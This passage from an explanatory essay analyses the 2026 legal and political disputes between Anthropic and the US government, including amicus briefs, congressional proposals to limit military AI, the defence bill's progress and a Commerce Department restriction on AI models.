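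Support for this view crosses party lines. EFF, the free-speech group FIRE and the libertarian Cato Institute signed FIRE et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026). A taxpayers' group filed another brief on Anthropic's side, according to BCLP (2026), the law firm that wrote it. A brief published by the Society for the Rule of Law, a conservative lawyers' group, treated Anthropic's freedom to configure its products as equivalent to the Pentagon's freedom to refuse to buy them.

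The line between changing suppliers and punishing one is hard to draw. A department that no longer trusts a product has a reason to keep it out of its contractors' work too, because the contractors' software ends up in the department's systems. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, argued that the formal letter restricted customers only when they used Claude "as a direct part of" Pentagon contracts. If that is right, the designation had much the same practical effect as a thorough change of supplier, apart from the damage done by the label. Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic and Trump's order to unrelated agencies are much clearer cases of punishment.

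FIRE and its allies would go further than Rozenshtein. They accept that the Pentagon can generally choose its contractors, but argue that even ending a contract is unlawful if the motive is retaliation. Legality would then depend on officials' motives, which the two courts disagreed about.

A rule against punishment also protects the company much better than it protects the public. If the Pentagon had quietly ended the contract and bought the same surveillance from a rival, Anthropic would have had little to complain about, but Americans would have had no more privacy.

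### Limits written by Congress

Ball and other experts told Metz that a contract dispute was a poor way to settle these questions and that Congress should pass firmer laws. Legislators have the mandate that Amodei lacks. Google deleted its weapons pledge, and a new defence secretary can rewrite a directive, but neither could do the same to a statute. A law would also bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used, so no developer could win business by offering to drop the limit.

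Most of the proposals in 2026 came from Democrats, although Republican senator Thom Tillis called the administration's treatment of Anthropic "sophomoric" (Axios, *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying*, 2026). The table compares three of the proposals, using summaries from Senator Slotkin's office (2026), Senator Gillibrand's office (*Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill*, 2026) and the Arms Control Association (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

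| Proposal | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, 17 March | No killing without human authorisation | No use of AI to spy on Americans | No launch by AI |
| Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, 2 June | No offensive weapons that are fully autonomous | No mass domestic surveillance | No targeting or launch by AI |
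| Senate committee's draft defence bill, June | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", with means to supervise and stop a weapon | Less specific than the other Democratic proposals | No AI decision to launch |

The committee's text has the best chance of becoming law because it is part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Slotkin took the fact that the bill's base text included such limits as a sign that both parties agreed on them, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

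The committee's text would require that operators be able to interrupt a weapon and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected targets. It would also require the Pentagon to record failures and near misses. These requirements go beyond the Pentagon's existing directive. But the committee kept the directive's vague phrase about "appropriate levels" of judgment, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

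Some of the other limits may also be looser than they sound. Slotkin's office says her bill would ban killing without human authorisation, but Responsible Statecraft quotes the same flexible phrase about "appropriate" judgment from the bill. González, a critic the publication interviewed, said it was misleading to suggest that the proposed legislation would "prohibit" the military's use of AI.

The committee's text is vaguest on surveillance. If Congress passes it unchanged, suppliers and officials may again have to fight over bulk data on Americans when they negotiate contracts.

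Any limit would be hard to enforce on classified systems. According to MeriTalk, another bill from June would protect Pentagon staff who report misuse of AI. That could work better than a contract term, because staff can see uses that a supplier can't. The committee would assign autonomous weapons testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two thirds.

Congress hadn't finished the defence bill by early December. The Senate committee approved its version 18–9 on 12 June, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. A vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed in July, when Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the level of spending. The House passed its version 219–206 on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists a programme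 for reporting AI incidents among the bill's provisions, but no limits on autonomous weapons.

Negotiators were working on a combined bill in late November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, because Democrats had won control of both chambers for the next Congress and Republicans wanted to pass their own priorities first. Meanwhile, the Pentagon published milestones on 3 December for setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command by next October, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

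### The same arguments in June 2026

In February the government wanted fewer limits than Anthropic did, but in June it wanted more, when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. People who backed one side in February because they preferred its limits would probably dislike the result of letting the same side decide in June.

AFPI's principle supports the government in both cases. If accountable officials may decide how the military uses a model, they may presumably also decide that a model is too dangerous to sell. But how they did so is harder to defend on the same principle, because the order gave no details of the danger, so voters had little basis for judging the decision. AFPI's worry about dependence applies here too, but this time the government made the supply unreliable, and private customers lost a product overnight.

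Anthropic's right to refuse a sale doesn't give it a right to make one, so Amodei's February statement didn't entitle the company to keep Fable 5 on the market. In June, Anthropic again claimed to understand its model better than officials did, and outside experts mostly agreed. But its judgment deserved more trust in February, when acting on it meant losing business, than in June, when acting on it would have kept a new product on sale.

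The distinction between changing suppliers and punishing one is less useful here because the Commerce Department was acting as a regulator, not a customer. Ball's objection would apply if officials had used the jailbreak as an excuse to hurt Anthropic, but they made a similar request to OpenAI, which is evidence against that.

The bigger difficulty for FIRE and its allies is that their argument could also limit the government's power to require safeguards. They argued that a developer's safeguards are a form of expression, so the government cannot order their removal, just as it cannot tell a newspaper what to print. By the same reasoning, officials would need a very strong justification to order a developer to add a safeguard. A serious risk of cyberattacks might be enough, but the argument could threaten milder safety laws that some of Anthropic's supporters want.

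Congress could have settled in advance what evidence officials need for such an order, how long a company has to respond and who reviews the decision. Anthropic asked for such a law. The military bills wouldn't have provided one, since they cover what the Pentagon does with AI and not what the public may use. Barely a day passed between Amazon's warning to the White House and the order, so even a good law would have had to leave the immediate decision to officials.
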